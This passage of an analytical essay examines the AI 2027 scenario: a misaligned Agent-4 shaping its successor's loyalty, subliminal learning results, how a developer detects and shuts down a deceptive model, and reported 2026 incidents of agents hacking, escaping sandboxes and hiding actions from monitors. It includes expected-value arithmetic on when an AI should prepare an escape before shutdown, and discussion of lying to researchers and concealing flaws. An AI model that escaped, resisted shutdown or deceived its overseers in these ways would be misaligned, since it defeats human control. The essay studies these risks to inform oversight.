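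One of AI 2027's authors replied that it was quite plausible that Agent-4, and so Agent-5, would care enough about people to keep almost all of them alive, though perhaps living strangely and without power. But an AI that cared only about total value might kill everyone to speed up its industry very slightly, and one with a rule against killing might find a loophole.

The reader seems to be right about the tension. Agent-5 accepts a delay of a few years rather than risk a coup in 2027. By the same reasoning, it should be willing to give up a little to keep people alive in case Agent-4 later decides it values them. The ending therefore requires either that Agent-4's drives include no concern for people at all, or that Agent-5 decides the question on Agent-4's behalf.

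Agent-5 might well shape Agent-4's goals. Agent-4 would probably want Agent-5's help in working out what those goals are, just as officials in the story come to rely on Agent-5's advice, and a much smarter adviser could lead Agent-4 to almost any conclusion. Agent-5 could then largely decide what Agent-4 wanted while still serving it faithfully.

### Traits that models pass on by accident

Agent-5 could also pick up some of Agent-4's traits without anyone planning it. In subliminal learning, one model acquires another's trait from data unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiments by Cloud and colleagues (2025). They told a teacher model that it was obsessed with, say, cats, and had it continue lists of numbers. They then trained a student model on the numbers, and it sometimes started naming cats as its favourite animal. They found the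 effect in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 models and a small open model.

This could easily happen between Agent-3 and Agent-4, because Agent-4 starts as a copy of Agent-3. But Agent-5 has a very different architecture, and Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between different base models. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports the same for a skill, counting letters. Learning from a teacher's answers to unrelated questions improved a student with the same base model, though the student remained far below the teacher's 97.6% accuracy. A student with a different base model scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for one that had learned from an ordinary teacher.

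In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did find some transfer between different models, but it was much weaker. They trained thousands of small student models on number lists from teachers that favoured a particular animal, then counted the students whose preference for that animal was stronger than in any comparison student.

| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison student | Median rise in preference among them |
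|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

The top three rows are for Pythia, a family of small open models. These results count against the claim in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) that teacher and student must start from the same weights. They fit better with *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), which attributes the weaker transfer between models to model-specific parts of the signal.

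Agent-5 is hard to place in this table. Its architecture is new, but Agent-4 creates it by rewriting Agent-4's own network, so some of Agent-4's traits might carry over directly.

Accidental transfer might not help Agent-4, because Agent-4 wants Agent-5 to have a different goal from its own. Agent-5 is supposed to be single-minded about protecting Agent-4. Agent-4 is not single-minded itself, and its stray urges could interfere with that goal if Agent-5 inherited them. Traits can also change as they pass from one model to another. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that students sometimes develop a preference similar but not identical to the teacher's.

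Agent-4 could try to use the effect deliberately by training a copy of itself to have the loyalty it wanted, then using that copy as the teacher. Tang and colleagues got more consistent transfer when the student wrote the text and the teacher supplied its own probabilities for each next word or word fragment. Developers increasingly use this method. But a liking for bears or elephants is very different from a loyalty that would last as Agent-5 became far more intelligent.

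### What OpenBrain gets if Agent-4 fails or waits

If Agent-4 fails to make Agent-5 loyal to itself, Agent-5 is more likely to have goals that neither OpenBrain nor Agent-4 chose than to follow OpenBrain's Spec, and it might be just as dangerous to people as one loyal to Agent-4. The difficulty of aligning a successor is therefore a good reason to doubt that Agent-5 would serve Agent-4, as it does in AI 2027, but a much weaker reason to expect Agent-5 to be safe.

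People would gain more if Agent-4 doubted its abilities and waited. Gatlen thinks the delay could lead to better outcomes, and he expects a worried Agent-4 to put real effort into finding Agent-5's faults. OpenBrain could then learn something true about Agent-5 from Agent-4, even though Agent-4 is misaligned, as long as the two models' interests conflicted.

If Agent-4 couldn't trust any successor, it might try to escape or gain power by itself instead of waiting, as Alex does in Cotra's scenario and Sable does in Yudkowsky and Soares's. It would then have to succeed with only the abilities it already had, while people could still switch it off.

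## Whether the developer would notice and stop

In the race ending of AI 2027, the Oversight Committee could switch Agent-4 off in October 2027 but votes 6 to 4 to keep using it. In the slowdown ending, Agent-4 is the same, but public pressure and the members' own fears of misalignment tip the vote 6 to 4 the other way.

A real company would notice and stop only if warning signs appeared, they were strong enough to justify stopping, and its leaders acted on them while rivals kept going. AI companies had several chances to act on warning signs while rivals kept going in 2026.

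### How OpenBrain stops Agent-4

The committee leaves Agent-4 running at first, but OpenBrain locks the memory that its copies share, so half a million of them have to write to each other in English on Slack. Weaker models are fast enough to read all of these messages. Agent-4 now mostly sticks to its tasks, but it has already told many lies, and separate copies have to invent new ones to support them. The safety team collects the lies and uses them to train a lie detector. OpenBrain already had lie detectors, but it ignored them because they raised so many false alarms.

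OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside researchers, which gives it five times as much alignment expertise. They take saved versions of Agent-4 from one week ago, two weeks ago and so on, keep them apart, and ask each the same questions about its research. All of them claim that the work is too complicated for people to understand, which is the easiest story for them to come up with independently. When the researchers press for details, the versions contradict one another. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down only after learning that it has mostly solved interpretability and hidden the results so that it could align the next model to itself. According to AI 2027, most people would have needed far less evidence than OpenBrain's leaders did.

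OpenBrain builds the replacement, Safer-1, from the early training of Agent-2 and leaves out neuralese. Safer-1 thinks in English, and OpenBrain doesn't train those thoughts to look nice. Other software rewords them to make it harder to hide messages in them. Safer-1 speeds up algorithmic research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4 by that time. It is misaligned too, because its training rewards much the same things, but people can read its plans before they get far.

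Hundreds of researchers then use Safer-1 as a testbed. They try many training methods, read the resulting models' thoughts, and compare them with the Spec. By January 2028 this produces Safer-2, which is readable, aligned and about as capable as Agent-4 was in October. OpenBrain loses its lead over DeepCent because of the detour, but pulls ahead again because the President has sold it most of the computing power of the five American companies trailing it. The sale raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%.

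OpenBrain uses Agent-4's help to train Safer-1, because people can't keep up with the research alone and the staff think they can keep Agent-4 under control. A misaligned model therefore still influences its replacement's training, which is the problem the shutdown should have solved. AI 2027 deals with this only in a note.

### Why the authors don't recommend it

Soon people are again unable to check their AIs. Safer-3 isn't fully readable, but the case for its safety is good enough that researchers let it design Safer-4, a superintelligence that arrives in April 2028. AIs write most of the tests and most of the argument that Safer-4 is safe. Some staff beg for more time, but OpenBrain refuses because DeepCent is close behind. Safer-4 turns out to be aligned, but if it had been misaligned, nobody would have known until it was too late.

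Power also ends up with very few people. The enlarged committee, which must approve any change to the Spec, consists of five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials.

AI Futures Project prefers slowing down to racing, but it rejects many of the other choices made in both endings. In an interview with Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo called the slowdown ending a "terrifying path" and warned against aiming for it.

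The team has since published the path it would prefer, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Kokotajlo discussed with Rodriguez and Cox. In that scenario, the United States and China make a mutually verifiable deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a cautious decade spent solving alignment. No committee has to decide within weeks whether to trust the model that runs its research.

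### Whether Agent-4 would accept a shutdown

In his MIRI essay, Harms finds "wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown ending and calls it an exercise in hope, though he approves of such exercises when they are clearly labelled. He thinks Agent-4 would have read AI 2027 and would know that a committee might shut it down. AI 2027 asks why Agent-4 would bother to escape its datacentre, and Harms points to the slowdown ending as the reason. He expects it to escape as a precaution and, if a scandal then led to a shutdown, to campaign for recognition as a person. He thinks countries such as India, Russia or Saudi Arabia might happily host it.

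A reader of AI 2027 raised a similar objection, asking how anyone could plan and test locking Agent-4's memory without it noticing, since it handles OpenBrain's cybersecurity. Agent-4 also had good reason to prepare for losing the vote. For instance, it could have let a competitor steal its weights or given better advice to the officials who wanted to go faster.

Kokotajlo called this the best objection the team had received so far. He had thought of it before publication but didn't change the story, because he could see ways it might make sense. Agent-4 might be brilliant at AI research but mediocre at office politics, or the committee might act before Agent-4 heard of the decision. If Agent-4 were good enough at politics to win the vote, the story would lead to the race ending. Nobody playing Agent-4 in the team's exercises had tried the reader's strategies, though Kokotajlo conceded that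 the players may have lacked imagination. By 2026, AI Futures Project considered it plausible that Agent-4 would not "go down without a fight", and wrote its new scenario accordingly.

Agent-4 could reasonably choose not to escape, because OpenBrain would punish an attempted escape much more harshly than lies about research, and escaped copies would soon fall behind other AIs.

The disagreement depends on how likely Agent-4 is to get caught preparing an escape and how much escaped copies would be worth to it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Agent-4 sees a 50% chance of a shutdown and that escaped copies would be worth 20% as much to it as its place at OpenBrain. If it does nothing, it can expect to keep 50% of the value of that place. If it prepares an escape and nobody notices, it can expect 50% + (50% × 20%), or 60%. If it would lose everything by getting caught, preparing is worthwhile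 only when the chance of getting caught is below about 17%. If escaped copies were worth 50% as much, the limit would rise to 33%.

In the 2026 rewrite, Agent-4 lets a foreign government steal the weights, which makes the copies more valuable and the escape easier to deny. This behavior is more believable than its passivity in the slowdown ending.

### Whether warning signs appear

There were many real warning signs in 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and in September one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

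That number is less reassuring than it looks, because it comes from a period when OpenAI was reviewing its models' activity in response to the July attack. The company may have missed many of these incidents when they happened. OpenAI was also slow to recognise the attack itself: by its own account, it concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in.

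METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, also found several weaknesses when they carried out a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they haven't verified the fixes.

OpenAI's own tests were somewhat more reassuring. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This is useful evidence about today's agents, but much weaker evidence about a model like Agent-4, which is better at hacking than any of OpenBrain's staff and could exploit much harder routes.

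OpenAI has also reported that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, has become harder to monitor. That reasoning may still be readable and far from neuralese. But the slowdown ending works because OpenBrain can go back to a model whose thoughts people can read. If the best models' reasoning is already becoming less readable, a company that wanted its own Safer-1 would have to give up more to get it.

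The record also includes only incidents that somebody noticed. The agents behind the July attack left tens of thousands of messages, but a model trying to look aligned would leave much less evidence. The 2026 record is therefore good evidence that careless misbehaviour is discovered, sometimes late, but it provides little evidence about whether a model that took care to hide its misbehaviour would be caught.

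### Whether the signs are strong enough to act on

Harms expects many alarms, all so ambiguous that leaders learn to ignore them. A model might sometimes behave terribly and sometimes cooperate superbly. Leaders used to managing people would look for better management techniques, when they needed a fundamentally different kind of mind. He thinks even the leaked memo in AI 2027 would change little, because many serious people would dismiss the newspaper's story as hyperbole.

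The 2026 incidents did not have this ambiguity, because people can object to an AI breaking into another company without knowing its motives. Agent-4 does nothing so obvious, and OpenBrain has to infer its motives from indirect signs.

The table follows an official who initially thinks there is a 20% chance that Agent-4 is adversarially misaligned. The figures are invented, and each piece of evidence is treated as independent of the others.

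| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if Agent-4 is misaligned | Chance if it is aligned | Official's estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception probes often go off | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| Adding noise improves its alignment work | 70% | 20% | 57% |
| Isolated versions contradict one another about their research | 80% | 2% | 98% |

The probes barely change the estimate. When the committee votes, it has only the first two pieces of evidence. It gets the third after OpenBrain has locked the shared memory and begun questioning isolated versions of Agent-4, so a committee that waits for proof before restricting Agent-4 may never get that proof.

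Locking the memory is the most useful idea in the slowdown ending, and it doesn't depend on the miracles. It is much less disruptive than shutting Agent-4 down, so an official who thought 57% was too low to justify a shutdown could still think it high enough to justify a week of isolation and questions. In the race ending, OpenBrain instead makes fixes that remove the warning signs, so it loses its chance to learn more.

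Evidence that a model is safe can also be weaker than it looks. Harms likes Safer-1's readable reasoning, but he objects to how OpenBrain gets from it to Safer-2, because selecting hard for models that seem safe can produce models that seem safe but aren't. Suppose OpenBrain tries 20 training methods, two of which produce aligned models, and reading the models' thoughts exposes 90% of the misaligned ones. On average, the two aligned models and 1.8 misaligned ones would pass. Even with this fairly good test, nearly half of the models that passed would be misaligned.

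The closest real case of a developer acting on test results came in September 2026, when Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is the best evidence against Harms's prediction, since the company gave up a major release without waiting for the model to harm anyone.

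The parallel with Agent-4 has limits. Testers can observe a model exceeding its scope, but Agent-4 recognises OpenBrain's tests and behaves well in them. OpenBrain also never releases Agent-4 to the public in either ending. Agent-4 does its damage in OpenBrain's own research, and a company can keep using a model for research after cancelling its release.

### Whether leaders stop while rivals advance

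OpenAI paused training twice in about two months. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI said the pause lasted two weeks for the training that prepares its latest models for release, and that it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. After the September incident it paused again for 11 days, then resumed training and internal use of its best models on 1 October.

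Anthropic also slowed down after its models broke into three organisations during misconfigured tests. It said in August that it had halted external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

These pauses are evidence against step 6, in which the committee carries on because it fears a rival. Both companies stopped despite having strong competitors. Harms had expected only alignment researchers to care when agents tried to escape or lied to their operators. He was wrong, at least about incidents as public as these.

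The pauses were short, however. DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain, so the committee could have paused for 11 days, as OpenAI did, and kept a lead of about seven weeks. At a multiplier of 50, that pause would forgo about 18 months' worth of ordinary algorithmic progress. Replacing Agent-4 with an aligned model took three months, and the committee could not have paused that long without losing the lead.

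OpenAI used its September pause to patch software, tighten network restrictions, and improve its monitoring and its systems for shutting agents down, then resumed training and using its frontier models. Such repairs make it harder for a model to escape, but they wouldn't change Agent-4's goals, and Agent-4 doesn't need to leave its datacentre. The repairs also fit Harms's prediction that leaders will respond with better oversight of the models they have.

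In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain replaces its most capable model with one that speeds up algorithmic research less than a third as much. OpenAI's pauses are evidence that leaders will stop to fix a fault, but they involved a much smaller sacrifice, since neither required the company to abandon its most capable model.

OpenAI's method of checking its repairs would also be risky with a model like Agent-4. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, then fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. This seems sensible with today's agents, but Agent-4, which does similar work for OpenBrain, could report most of the flaws it found and conceal a few. A decision to restart would then depend partly on the suspected model's honesty.

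Harms doubts that even a longer pause would hold. If either the United States or China went back to older models, he expects the other to overtake it. If both paused, he expects people who wanted faster progress to take models to other countries and continue there. He thinks only a global moratorium would be likely to work, but that it would be extremely hard to arrange. The 2026 pauses don't test this, because each company chose when to stop and restarted before the pause had lasted long enough for competitors to overtake it.
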